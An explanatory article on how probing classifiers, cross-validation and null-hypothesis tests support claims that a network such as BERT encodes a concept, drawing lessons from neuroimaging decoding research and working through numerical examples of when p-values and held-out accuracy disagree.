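# Cross-validated prediction and null-hypothesis testing as evidence for what a neural network encodes

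## What does it mean to say that a network encodes a concept?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal workings. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from the list before it. These numbers depend on weights that training adjusted over many examples, and they mean nothing to a human reader on their own. Researchers therefore look for correspondences between the numbers and familiar concepts, such as whether a word is a noun, where a city lies, or whether a statement is true. When they find one, they commonly report that the network "encodes" or "represents" the concept.

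The evidence that a network encodes a concept is very often that a small classifier can be trained to predict the concept from the network's activations. Researchers disagree about how much this shows, and the dispute is older than language models. It began among neuroscientists who decoded pictures and words from brain scans. They came to distinguish two ways of supporting such a claim: rejecting a null hypothesis, and predicting data that the classifier has not seen.

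### Activations, probes and features

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 short film reviews, 500 positive and 500 negative, and wants to know whether a language model encodes the difference. The model might be the standard version of BERT (Google, 2018), which has twelve layers. BERT splits each review into tokens (words or pieces of words), and every layer computes a vector of 768 numbers, called an activation, for each token. The researcher averages the activations over all the tokens in a review to get one vector per review at each layer. This gives twelve tables, each with 1,000 rows and 768 columns, and a single column of labels that applies to all of them. The example follows an experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical practice in interpretability research, but uses whole reviews instead of single sentences from the film site IMDb.

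A probe is a small classifier or regression, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict the label from the activation. For a yes-or-no concept the usual choice is logistic regression. Given an activation $h$, it computes

$$P(\text{positive} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $w$ is a list of 768 weights, one for each number in the activation, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting the probe means finding the $w$ and $b$ under which the actual labels come out as probable as possible. The probe then calls a review positive whenever $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero. BERT itself does not change during any of this. As Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses, the network and the probe go through two separate rounds of training, and the probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network.

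The method has barely changed since. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) applies it to relations between concepts. The study takes activations from three points in every layer, averages them over all tokens, fits a logistic regression to the averages from each point, and tests each regression on held-out examples.

The weights $w$ also define a direction in the 768-dimensional space of activations. The further a review's activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the probe classifies the review as positive. A feature is a direction like this, or a learned unit, that someone has proposed as representing one concept. Candidate features can come from probes or from sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without labels. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear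 Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers using the phrase by December 2025, 447 of which appeared that year.

Their survey also shows how much a probe's result can depend on how the concept is defined. Researchers trained a small language model on records of Othello games and then probed it for the state of the board. When the probe had to tell black stones from white ones, it was right only 62–75% of the time. When it had to tell the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's, using the same network and games, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A researcher who had tested only black against white might have concluded that the model did not represent the board linearly. Lee and colleagues argue from cases like this that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model,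 the exact definition of the concept and the dataset. "BERT encodes sentiment" specifies the model but leaves the concept loosely defined and omits the place and the dataset.

### Decodable, learned, used

Even with all four in place, "encodes" can still mean at least three things.

The weakest claim is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations of reviews that were not used to fit the probe. This claim describes a statistical relation between activations and labels, and it is always relative to a type of probe. If any type of probe were allowed, the claim would be nearly trivial. The text of a review already contains whatever a reader needs to judge its sentiment, and BERT computes its activations from that text, so no layer can hold more information about the sentiment than the text did. But the layers can change the format of that information.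 *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation", gives the retina as the classic case. The signal leaving the eye carries information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear decoder can extract it only after further processing in the brain. This is why most researchers use only linear probes, which test whether the information is in a form that a single simple step could extract.

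A stronger claim is that the network has learned the concept, meaning that training made the concept easier to read from the network. Testing this requires a comparison with a network of the same design that never had the training. Even a network with random weights gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors, and an average over tokens keeps some information about which words occurred, which a probe can use. Belinkov notes that several studies found a good deal of decodable information in randomised networks. Yet the usual reasoning omits the comparison. In his summary, when a probe does well, "we say that the model has learned information relevant for the property".

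The strongest claim is that the network uses the concept, meaning that its behaviour depends on it. BERT was trained to fill in missing words. If it uses sentiment, then altering whatever in its activations carries the sentiment of the rest of the review should change its guess at the gap in "I would ___ recommend this film". The probe's accuracy is not direct evidence of this, because researchers fit and score a probe without looking at BERT's output.

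Explanations of what models do generally need this strongest sense. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines a version of BERT, tuned to judge grammar, that wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explains the mistake only if the model used part-of-speech information in its activations to judge the sentence. It isn't enough that a probe can predict parts of speech from those activations. Harding therefore says that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) restates the second condition as an experiment in which removing the information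 from the activations should reduce performance on the relevant task.

Neuroscience has the same gap between what a decoder can read and what the system uses. A linear decoder computes a weighted sum, which a single neuron could plausibly do, so researchers often call linearly decodable information an "explicit representation". Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, point out that researchers who use this phrase tacitly assume that downstream neurons actually read the information out. Baker and colleagues describe a task in which a subject watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of the nervous system may carry information about the motion of individual dots or clusters, and perhaps only some of them affect the judgement. Neuroscientists became convinced that one area represents motion because interfering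 with it altered monkeys' decisions.

The stronger of the three claims do not always imply the weaker ones. A network could use a concept that it stores in some curved or scattered format no linear probe can read, and it could use word identities that were just as readable before training. Baker and colleagues likewise do not regard their own levels (information, usable information, information in use) as nested. Still, each claim depends on a fact that the weaker ones leave open, and the mistake in practice is nearly always to infer that a network uses a concept because the concept can be decoded. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still reminds its readers that decodability does not imply reliance, five years after Belinkov's review made the same point. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov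 and colleagues observe that a feature may predict sentiment, may help a researcher steer the sentiment of a model's output, or may mediate the model's own judgement of sentiment, and that each of these needs its own test.

Neuroimaging researchers distinguished two kinds of result, a rejected null hypothesis and a successful prediction. The question is which of these three claims each kind of result justifies.

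### Rejecting a null hypothesis

A null hypothesis is a statement that a researcher tests by looking for evidence against it in the data. For the film reviews, it could be that activations and labels are unrelated. To test this, a researcher could take one of the 768 numbers at, say, the sixth layer and compare its average over the positive reviews with its average over the negative ones. The two averages will differ a little in any sample. If they differ by 0.2 standard deviations, then 0.2 is an effect size called Cohen's $d$, which measures the difference in units of the ordinary spread between reviews.

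The p-value answers a different question, which is how surprising such a difference would be if the null hypothesis were true. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, give the American Statistical Association's definition: the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the value observed. With $n = 500$ reviews in each group, the standard test statistic is

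$$t = d\sqrt{n/2} = 0.2 \times \sqrt{250} \approx 3.2,$$

and the p-value is about 0.0016. If the number had nothing to do with sentiment, a gap this large in either direction would turn up in about one sample in 600. By the usual convention, which rejects the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05, the difference is significant. It does not follow that the null hypothesis has a probability of 0.0016. The p-value, as *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?* explains, is a statement about data given a hypothesis, and turning it round requires further assumptions.

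As the sample grows, the p-value shrinks even if the effect size stays the same. With ten times as many reviews and the same gap of 0.2, $t$ is 10 and the p-value is below $10^{-22}$, so the researcher is far surer that the difference is not zero.

Another problem is that nobody had a reason to pick that one number at layer six out of BERT's 768 × 12 = 9,216. Even if none of them were related to sentiment, about 461 would pass a threshold of 0.05 on average. This is the multiple-comparisons problem, in which running more tests produces more "significant" results by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. That gives 0.05 / 9,216, or about 0.0000054, and the p-value of 0.0016 is far above it. To pass, a number would have to differ between the two groups by about 0.29 standard deviations. Other corrections are less strict and limit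 the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

### Predicting reviews the probe has not seen

In the prediction approach, we fit a probe and measure how often it is right. Measuring this on the same 1,000 reviews used to fit the probe is uninformative, because a probe with 768 weights can separate 900 or 1,000 points in a 768-dimensional space under almost any labeling. An unregularized logistic regression will fit the labels perfectly even if they are shuffled at random and no longer reflect whether a review is positive.

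Researchers therefore fit the probe on training data and score it on separate test data. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits so that every example is used for both training and testing. In the ten-fold version, the researcher divides the 1,000 reviews into ten groups of 100, fits a probe on nine of the groups, and uses it to predict the labels of the tenth. Repeating this with each group as the test set produces ten probes and one prediction for each review, made by a probe that was not trained on it. If 800 of the 1,000 predictions are correct, the held-out accuracy is 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, since half the reviews are positive. Unlike a p-value, this accuracy is itself a kind of effect size, and readers can understand it without statistical training.

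Strictly speaking, held-out accuracy is accuracy on data that was not used for fitting or selection, so researchers have to do all their tuning on the training data. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, for instance, rescales the activations using averages and spreads from the training data only. Choosing a layer is also tuning. If someone computes held-out accuracy for each of BERT's twelve layers and reports the best, they have used the test data to select a layer, and the reported accuracy will tend to be somewhat too high. That study reports the best layer's accuracy, but also the average over all layers, which does not have this problem.

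### Testing a held-out accuracy

A researcher can use both procedures together. Held-out accuracy is computed from a sample, so it can differ from 50% by chance. If each of the 1,000 predictions were an independent coin toss, the accuracy would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Chance would then almost never produce an accuracy of 80%, and an accuracy of 53% would have a p-value of about 0.03. The coin-toss model is only approximate because any two of the ten probes share most of their training data.

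A safer method is to produce the luck directly. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns the entire ten-fold procedure, notes the accuracy, and does this $B$ times over. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of the $B = 100$ shuffles reaches the real accuracy, p is 1/101, or just under 0.01. This is the smallest p possible with 100 shuffles.

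*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this formula but randomises the network instead of the labels. It gives BERT new random weights each time and runs the same analysis on the new activations. This changes the null hypothesis, and so what a high accuracy is evidence for. Higher accuracy than with shuffled labels is evidence that sentiment can be decoded from BERT's activations, while higher accuracy than with randomised networks is evidence that training made it easier to decode. An accuracy of 80% could easily pass one test and fail the other.

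## How did neuroimaging come to separate testing from prediction?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures the oxygen level of blood in the brain, which changes with the activity of nearby neurons. The scanner records one number every second or two for each of many thousands of small volumes, called voxels. When researchers began using fMRI in the 1990s, they mostly wanted to know where in the brain a mental process takes place, and they tested a null hypothesis at every voxel to find out.

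Neuroimaging took up prediction later than testing. In *Classical Statistics and Statistical Learning in Imaging Neuroscience*, Bzdok (2017) singles out a 2001 study in which James Haxby and colleagues used the pattern of activity across part of the visual system to identify the category of object a person was looking at. They could still do this without data from the fusiform gyrus, a region known to respond to objects. Within a few years researchers were calling such work "brain decoding" or "mind-reading", but they wrote little about how it related to the tests they already used. The word "prediction" also caused confusion, because neuroimagers who wrote that brain activity "predicted" behaviour had often meant only that the two were correlated in the data at hand. Bzdok tries to sort this out with a series of imagined studies.

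### Forty people looking at faces and houses

In the first of these studies, 40 adults lie in a scanner and look at pictures of 60 faces and 60 houses for two seconds each. The researcher wants to know how the brain processes faces.

The classical analysis takes one voxel at a time and models its signal $y$ at time $t$ as

$$y(t) = \beta_{\text{face}}\,x_{\text{face}}(t) + \beta_{\text{house}}\,x_{\text{house}}(t) + c + \text{error},$$

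where $x_{\text{face}}$ is 1 while a face is on the screen and 0 otherwise, $x_{\text{house}}$ does the same for houses, and $c$ is a baseline. (In practice researchers delay and stretch these two signals, because blood flow takes several seconds to respond.) Fitting the model to one person's scans gives two coefficients. Their difference, $D = \beta_{\text{face}} - \beta_{\text{house}}$, measures how much more strongly the voxel responds to faces than to houses. To draw a conclusion about people in general, researchers usually compute $D$ for each person and test whether its average differs from zero:

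$$t = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D/\sqrt{40}},$$

where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of $D$ across the 40 people. If the average is half a standard deviation, $t$ is about 3.2 and the p-value about 0.003. Taken alone, that result would lead the researcher to conclude that this spot in the brain responds more strongly to faces than to houses. Repeating the test everywhere produces a map.

Decoding goes in the opposite direction, predicting the picture from brain activity. The researcher trains a classifier on the activity of many voxels at once in some of the scans, then uses it to predict whether the person was looking at a face or a house in the remaining scans. This is the same procedure as fitting a probe to BERT's activations and scoring it on held-out reviews. If enough of the predictions are correct, the researcher concludes that the pattern of activity across these voxels carries information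 about the kind of picture.

That conclusion covers all the voxels together and does not identify which of them matter. Varoquaux and Thirion (2014), in *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging*, describe decoding as an omnibus test, one that assesses a model as a whole. They argue that it is a different test from the voxel-by-voxel analysis, though many researchers thought of it as a more sensitive version. They add that its conclusion is narrow, since a classifier that separates faces from houses does not show how the same regions respond to letters.

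The two analyses can easily give different results. Suppose that faces raise the activity of one voxel and lower that of its neighbour by the same amount. The average over the pair does not change, but a classifier can use both voxels by giving them opposite weights. Before running voxel-by-voxel tests, researchers usually blur the images, which mixes each voxel's signal with its neighbours'. Blurring helps with noise and with differences in anatomy between people, and it does not harm a comparison of averages. But it also removes fine-grained patterns like the one in these two voxels, so researchers who want to decode often skip it, as Bzdok notes.

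Not everyone accepted that testing and prediction differed much. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, whom Bzdok quotes, argued in 2009 that "all demonstrations of functionally specialized responses represent an implicit mindreading". Friston is right if the only question is whether an association exists. If activity depends on the picture, someone who knows the activity can guess the picture at least slightly better than chance. But testing and prediction establish the association differently, and they can go wrong in different ways.

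### Proofs, checks and two ways to be fooled

Both analyses are meant to support a claim that goes beyond the scans collected. The t-test uses all the data and relies on mathematics to justify generalising. If the 40 people are a random sample and the differences are roughly normally distributed, statisticians can prove how $t$ behaves when the null hypothesis is true, without scanning anyone else. A researcher who decodes leaves part of the data out of fitting and uses it to check the classifier directly.

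Bzdok presents this as a contrast between theoretical guarantees and empirical evaluation, though he also describes the theory behind the empirical side. The central quantity in that theory is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of data points that a type of classifier can label correctly whatever the labels are. For a linear probe on 768 numbers, it is 769. The theory uses this dimension to limit how far accuracy on new data can fall below accuracy on the training data. With only 900 training reviews, the limit is too loose to be useful, so in practice people rely on held-out data. That empirical check also assumes that the held-out items come from the same distribution as the training items and are independent of them.

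A brain has so many voxels that each approach fails in a characteristic way. The t-tests face the multiple-comparisons problem on a larger scale than with BERT's 9,216 numbers. With 100,000 voxels and 40 people, a voxel needs an average difference of about 0.95 standard deviations to pass a Bonferroni correction, compared with 0.32 for a single test. Neuroimagers have spent decades devising corrections that lose less statistical power, many of which rely on neighbouring voxels having similar signals.

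The problem for the classifier is overfitting, or fitting noise, which is how a probe can reproduce even shuffled labels perfectly. Each possible set of weights is in effect a hypothesis about how the voxels relate to the pictures, and training searches a vast number of them for one that fits. Bzdok contrasts this with the classical approach, which tests the same hypothesis in many voxels. Restricting the analysis to a small region chosen in advance helps with both problems.

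Some methods combine held-out prediction with the problem of multiple comparisons. In a searchlight analysis, the researcher fits a separate classifier to the small neighbourhood around each voxel and maps the accuracies. Each accuracy comes from held-out scans, but there are thousands of them, so the highest will be high partly by luck, as with the best of BERT's twelve layers.

### Double dipping and peeking

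Neuroimagers use the terms "double dipping" and "circular analysis" for selecting a result and testing it on the same data. Suppose a researcher measures anxiety in 40 people, correlates it with the activity of each of 100,000 voxels, keeps the voxels with the strongest correlations, and then reports how strongly those voxels correlate with anxiety. Even if anxiety were unrelated to the activity of any voxel, about 100 voxels would show a correlation above 0.47 by chance, each with a p-value below 0.002. Those p-values would be meaningless, because the formula is valid only if the researcher picked the voxel before looking at the data.

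Selection can also happen inside an algorithm. In another of Bzdok's imagined studies, a researcher predicts the ages of 1,200 people from their brain scans using the LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of its weights to exactly zero. A few voxels have nonzero weights, and the researcher wants to know which of them are statistically significant. An ordinary test on the same scans isn't valid, because the LASSO selected those voxels for their association with age in those scans. The researcher has to run the test on a separate part of the data, which reduces statistical power, or use newer methods that adjust the p-values for the selection.

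The corresponding mistake in prediction is peeking, or data snooping, in which the held-out data influences how the researcher builds the classifier. In Bzdok's example, which uses the same 1,200 people, the researcher ranks more than 100,000 voxels by how much they differ between men and women, keeps the top 10,000, and trains a classifier on those to predict a person's sex. If the researcher repeats the ranking within each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training scans, the held-out accuracy is a fair estimate of how well the whole procedure works, including the voxel selection. If the researcher ranks the voxels only once, using everyone's scans, the test scans influence which voxels are selected.

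Choosing features with all the data before cross-validating can greatly inflate accuracy. Suppose a researcher shuffles the labels of the 1,000 film reviews, so that there is nothing to predict. She ranks all 9,216 of BERT's numbers by how well they separate the shuffled "positive" reviews from the "negative" ones, then runs ten-fold cross-validation on the best 20. If the numbers were independent of one another, the probe would be right about 66% of the time. Each probe is tested only on reviews it wasn't fitted to, and a reader who knew only that would take 66% of 1,000 for overwhelming evidence. Redoing the ranking in each fold, with only the training reviews, brings the accuracy back to about 50%.

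Choosing variables by looking at the labels is a normal part of building a predictive model, as long as only the training data are used, but it invalidates an ordinary significance test on the same data. This may be the most useful of Bzdok's comparisons, because a researcher trained in one tradition can easily carry a habit into the other without noticing that different rules apply.

### The case for prediction

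The contrast predates Bzdok, who draws on the statistician Leo Breiman. Breiman argued in 2001 that his profession had split into two cultures, one that assumes a model of how the data arose and one that treats the process as a black box and tries to predict its output. Galit Shmueli developed the distinction between explaining and predicting in 2010, and Bzdok cites her for the point that variables with a significant association need not be good predictors, and vice versa. In psychology, Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued in 2017 that the field had concentrated so much on explaining behaviour that it had limited its ability to predict it, and that it would do better to borrow the methods and standards of machine learning.

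The arithmetic above provides one argument for their position. With 40 people and a Bonferroni correction, only voxels with an observed difference of at least 0.95 standard deviations reach significance. A voxel whose true difference is 0.5 can pass only if, by chance, the difference looks almost twice as large in the sample. Published effect sizes are therefore too large on average. An accuracy computed on properly held-out data does not have this bias, unless researchers also select which accuracies to report.

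Bzdok and Ioannidis (2019), in *Exploration, inference and prediction in neuroscience and biomedicine*, add a practical argument from psychiatry. More than 50 years of biological research into the causes of brain disease has established few causal pathways, and most mental disorders have few reliable biological markers. A model that predicted which patients will respond badly to a drug would be useful even if nobody knew why the model worked. But they do not think prediction should replace the older approach, because prediction often gives little insight into how a phenomenon comes about and even less into why.

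Bzdok concluded in 2017 that neither approach is superior in general. He supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single strategy can do best on every problem. That argument seems weak here, because one approach could still be better for the problems neuroimagers actually face. His better reason is that the two approaches measure different things. He also places them at the ends of a continuum, with many methods in between, such as shuffling the labels to get a p-value for a held-out accuracy. He counts both approaches as statistical inference, since both use a sample to learn about something beyond it.

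Two years later, he and Ioannidis used "inference" more narrowly, to mean working out which individual variables contribute to an outcome, and contrasted it with prediction. They also stopped trying to sort methods into two camps, and focused on the researcher's purpose instead. A researcher can use the same linear regression, with the same calculations, to explore a dataset, isolate the contribution of one variable, or forecast new cases.

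### The Pittsburgh competition

Decoding studies also differ in purpose. Some researchers want the prediction itself, while others use it as evidence about how the brain works. Hebart and Baker (2017), in *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function*, consider this distinction a major source of confusion in neuroimaging. Their main illustration is a contest that the University of Pittsburgh held in 2006, with a first prize of $10,000.

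The organisers scanned three people while they watched three films of about 20 minutes each, made from clips of the sitcom *Home Improvement*. The viewers later watched the films again and rated them moment by moment for qualities such as amusement, faces, language and music. Entrants received the scans for all three films but the ratings for only two, and had to predict the ratings for the third. The organisers scored them by the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. Battle, Chechik and Koller report in *Temporal and Cross-Subject Probabilistic Models for fMRI Prediction Tasks* that each scan had about 30,000 voxels and that the scanner produced one every 1.75 seconds. The two training films therefore gave fewer than 1,400 scans per person, so overfitting was a serious danger. But the test was strict, because it used a different film, a separate scanning session and ratings that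 the entrants did not have.

Three Italian researchers, Emanuele Olivetti, Diego Sona and Sriharsha Veeramachaneni, won the competition. According to Mind Hacks' *Mind-reading competition* (2006), their predictions reached a correlation of 0.86 for basic features such as whether music was playing. They were data scientists who said they had known little about the brain beforehand. When they looked at which voxels their model relied on, they found many in the ventricles, which are fluid-filled cavities, and in other regions where the signal typically reflects physiological noise such as pulse and breathing. Hebart and Baker suggest that the most predictive voxels may have been picking up head movements and changes in this noise. For example, a viewer who laughs also moves, and movement alters the signal. The location of the voxels does not prove this explanation. But fluid does not represent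 music or amusement, so a high correlation obtained partly from the ventricles is poor evidence about how the brain represents them.

The entry that came third out of forty raises a similar but less obvious difficulty. Battle and colleagues built a model in which each predicted rating depended on the viewer's voxels, that viewer's ratings just before and after, and the other two viewers' ratings at the same moment. Both additions improved the predictions a great deal over plain linear regression, and both were sensible, because films do not change from second to second and all three people were watching the same one. But they also mean that the prediction for one viewer drew partly on the brains of the other two. The result would overstate what could be read from that viewer's own brain at that moment.

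The organisers had asked for accurate predictions and got them, so none of this was cheating. They had also hoped to learn how the brain represents experience, but the scoring did not measure whether entries showed this. In 2007 they added a separate $5,000 neuroscience prize, which KDnuggets' *2007 Pittsburgh Brain Activity Interpretation Competition* (2007) announced alongside the prizes for prediction.

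### Cross-validating in order to interpret

Hebart and Baker's distinction does not map directly onto Bzdok's, with hypothesis tests used to understand the brain and cross-validation used to predict, because much decoding research uses cross-validation to understand the brain. For instance, researchers have used classifiers to show that the primary visual cortex holds information about an image that a person is keeping in memory. They scored their classifiers on held-out scans, but they wanted to know whether the information was there and had no plans to build a device that reads memories.

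That goal does not require high accuracy. A brain–computer interface that recognised a paralysed patient's choice between two options 53% of the time would be useless, but 53% is enough to show that a region carries some information about the choice, provided that it is reliably above the 50% expected from guessing. Establishing this requires a significance test, so papers usually combine the two statistical traditions, using cross-validation to estimate the accuracy and a null-hypothesis test to decide whether the region carries information. Hebart and Baker insist on the test even when the accuracy is very high.

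They also argue that a researcher with this goal may not need cross-validation at all. In their view, decoding has advantages over voxel-by-voxel tests because it analyses many voxels jointly and looks for information instead of raised activity. Predicting held-out data is mainly a guard against overfitting, and with some methods a permutation test on the full dataset could replace it. This is a fair criticism of Bzdok's faces-and-houses example, where the t-test and the classifier differ in whether the researcher splits the data, how many voxels enter the model, and whether the model predicts brain activity from the picture or the picture from brain activity. If the two methods reach different conclusions, the splitting may not be the reason.

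Hebart and Baker also warn against treating accuracy as a measure of how important a piece of information is to a brain region. Held-out accuracy is a kind of effect size, but it isn't standardised, because it depends on the researcher's choices. If a classifier can tell from a single scan whether someone saw a face or a house 55% of the time, averaging 16 scans from the same category before classifying raises its accuracy to about 69%, provided the noise in the scans is independent, even though nothing in the brain has changed. Comparing accuracies therefore makes sense within a study that treats all its conditions alike, but much less sense between studies. The same must hold for probes, since one researcher may average activations over a whole review and another may classify single tokens.

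Confounds need stricter treatment when the goal is interpretation. For prediction, Hebart and Baker say that a model can and should use a source of information outside brain activity if that source will be present wherever the model is applied. For interpretation, head movement is a confound even if it always accompanies amusement. Work on language models has both goals too. A company that attaches a probe to its model to flag dangerous requests wants prediction, and the probe may exploit the length of a request or its vocabulary as long as those clues persist in use. A researcher who says that BERT encodes sentiment is making an interpretive claim, and would have to withdraw it on learning that the positive reviews in the sample were just longer.

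## When do a small p-value and accurate prediction disagree?

A significance test and a held-out prediction may suggest different conclusions about the same data. In *Inference and Prediction Diverge in Biomedicine*, Bzdok, Engemann and Thirion (2020) investigated when this happens. They ran 113,400 analyses with linear models on datasets they had generated themselves, so they knew the true relation between the variables and the outcome.

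### Simulations and medical records

Each dataset had 40 variables and a numerical outcome, which the researchers computed as a weighted sum of the variables plus noise. They varied the sample size from 50 to 100,000 cases, the number of relevant variables from 1 to 40, and the amount of noise from none to ten times the basic level. The relevant variables shared none, half or 90% of their variation. In some datasets, they also transformed half of the relevant variables, for instance by squaring them or taking logarithms, so that a linear model no longer described how the data arose.

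For the testing side, they fitted an ordinary regression to all 40 variables and kept the smallest of the 40 p-values. For the prediction side, they let the LASSO choose variables, refitted a regression to the chosen ones, and scored it on held-out cases by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the actual outcome, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted one and $\bar{y}$ the average. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model does no better than guessing the average every time.

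Models that predicted new cases even modestly well usually had at least one significant variable, but models with a significant variable could explain anywhere from almost none to almost all of the variance in new cases. Noise lowered $R^2$ more consistently than it raised p-values. Correlation between the variables affected the p-values more than the predictions. If two variables rise and fall together, a regression cannot separate their contributions, so neither may be significant, yet the regression can still predict well from the pair.

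Part of this asymmetry arises because the researchers compared the smallest of 40 p-values with the accuracy of a whole model. Even if all 40 variables were irrelevant and independent, the smallest p-value would fall below 0.05 in $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%, of datasets. So it is not surprising that good prediction rarely occurred without a significant variable, or that a significant variable at that threshold was weak evidence of good prediction. Their observation that even very low p-values were a poor guide to prediction is harder to explain this way.

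Significance and prediction agreed more consistently at the largest sample size, 100,000 cases. When every dataset has the same number of cases, a smaller p-value generally means a stronger association, so the two measures tend to rank the datasets similarly. This agreement doesn't count against the idea that large samples make p-values uninformative, because at 100,000 cases the conventional threshold falls very near the bottom of that ranking, and even weak associations pass it.

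Bzdok and colleagues also reanalysed several medical datasets common in statistics textbooks. In one, they related eight facts about mothers to the birth weights of 189 babies. Three of the eight were significant, the strongest with a p-value of 0.002, but a model with all eight explained only 8% of the variance in babies not used to fit it. In another, they estimated the lung capacity of 654 people from age, height, sex and smoking. All four variables were significant, but height alone gave an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.74, and adding the other three raised it only to 0.76. A variable such as smoking can affect lung capacity and still add almost nothing to the prediction, especially if few people in the sample smoke or another variable already provides most of the same information.

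A third dataset, of 87 men, looks like the opposite case. Eight measures together predicted the level of prostate-specific antigen, a molecule that doctors use in cancer screening, with an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.42, and cancer volume alone reached 0.25. Yet none of the measures was significant in a regression that included all eight, where cancer volume had the smallest p-value, 0.081. A test of cancer volume by itself would have found the association easily, because an $R^2$ of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which in 87 men has a p-value of about one in a million.

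### One weak clue and a million reviews

A single variable is enough to show how a minute p-value can accompany useless prediction. Suppose that one of BERT's 9,216 numbers has a correlation of $r = 0.01$ with the sentiment label in $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ independent reviews, half of them positive. The test statistic for a correlation is

$$t = \frac{r\sqrt{n-2}}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = \frac{0.01 \times \sqrt{999{,}998}}{\sqrt{0.9999}} \approx 10,$$

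and the p-value is about $10^{-23}$.

To find out how well the number predicts sentiment, we need the gap between the two classes. For classes of equal size, Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Associations Redux*, give the conversion $r = d/\sqrt{d^2+4}$, where $d$ is Cohen's $d$. Solving for $d$ gives

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} \approx 0.02.$$

The average positive review therefore differs from the average negative one by a fiftieth of a standard deviation. If the number follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both classes, the best rule is to put a threshold halfway between the two averages. Each class then has its average only 0.01 standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold, and the accuracy is

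$$\Phi(d/2) = \Phi(0.01) \approx 0.504,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The researcher can be practically certain that the association exists and will still classify only about 4,000 more reviews correctly, out of a million, than someone tossing a coin.

The Bonferroni correction makes no difference here because it protects against false positives, and this association is real. Correcting for all 9,216 numbers raises the threshold to a $t$ of about 4.5, which a correlation of 0.0046 would still exceed at this sample size.

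Switching to held-out accuracy does not help if the researcher reports only whether the accuracy beats chance. On another million reviews, an accuracy of 50.4% would have a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, which puts it eight standard errors above 50%, with a p-value of about $10^{-15}$. Cross-validation has an advantage in this example only because it produces a number, 50.4%, that is easy to recognize as weak. The researcher could have seen the same weakness in the correlation of 0.01 by looking at it instead of its p-value.

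### Many weak clues and 400 reviews

Prediction can also succeed where separate tests detect almost nothing. Suppose a layer has 768 numbers that are independent of one another and each have a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Each number averages 0.1 higher for positive reviews than for negative ones. The researcher has 200 positive and 200 negative reviews for training.

The observed difference on any one number has a standard error of

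$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{200} + \tfrac{1}{200}} = 0.1,$$

which is as large as the true difference. A typical $t$ is therefore 1. To pass a Bonferroni correction for 768 tests, $t$ must be about 4. A number whose $t$ is 1 on average reaches 4 with a probability of about 0.0014, and $768 \times 0.0014$ is about 1.1. So roughly one number survives, and a researcher who kept that one and discarded the rest would classify new reviews with an accuracy of $\Phi(0.05)$, or 52%.

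A simple classifier can use all 768 numbers. It gives each number a weight $\hat{w}_j$ equal to the difference between the two classes observed in training. For a new review, it multiplies each weight by how far the corresponding number is above or below the midpoint between the classes, then adds up the results. If the total is positive, it classifies the review as positive. Each weight is the true difference of 0.1 plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors in the estimated midpoints are small enough to ignore.

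For a new positive review, each number lies 0.05 above its midpoint on average. The average total is therefore

$$768 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 3.84.$$

The errors in the weights do not change this much, because they are as often positive as negative and mostly cancel. They do add to the scatter. The variance of the total is the sum of the squared weights, and a squared weight averages $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, half of it from the true difference and half from error. The standard deviation of the total is therefore

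$$\sqrt{768 \times 0.02} \approx 3.92.$$

The classifier labels a positive review correctly when the review's total is above zero, and by symmetry it is equally accurate on negative reviews. Its accuracy is $\Phi(3.84/3.92) = \Phi(0.98)$, or about 84%. With perfectly estimated weights, it would be 92%.

Significance tests can detect this kind of signal. Without any correction, about 131 of the 768 numbers would have p-values below 0.05, compared with about 38 by chance alone. A surplus that large is very strong evidence that something in the layer is related to sentiment. But the tests fail to identify which individual numbers are responsible. A single test of all 768 together would lead to the same conclusion as the classifier, which is close to what Varoquaux and Thirion meant when they called decoding an omnibus test.

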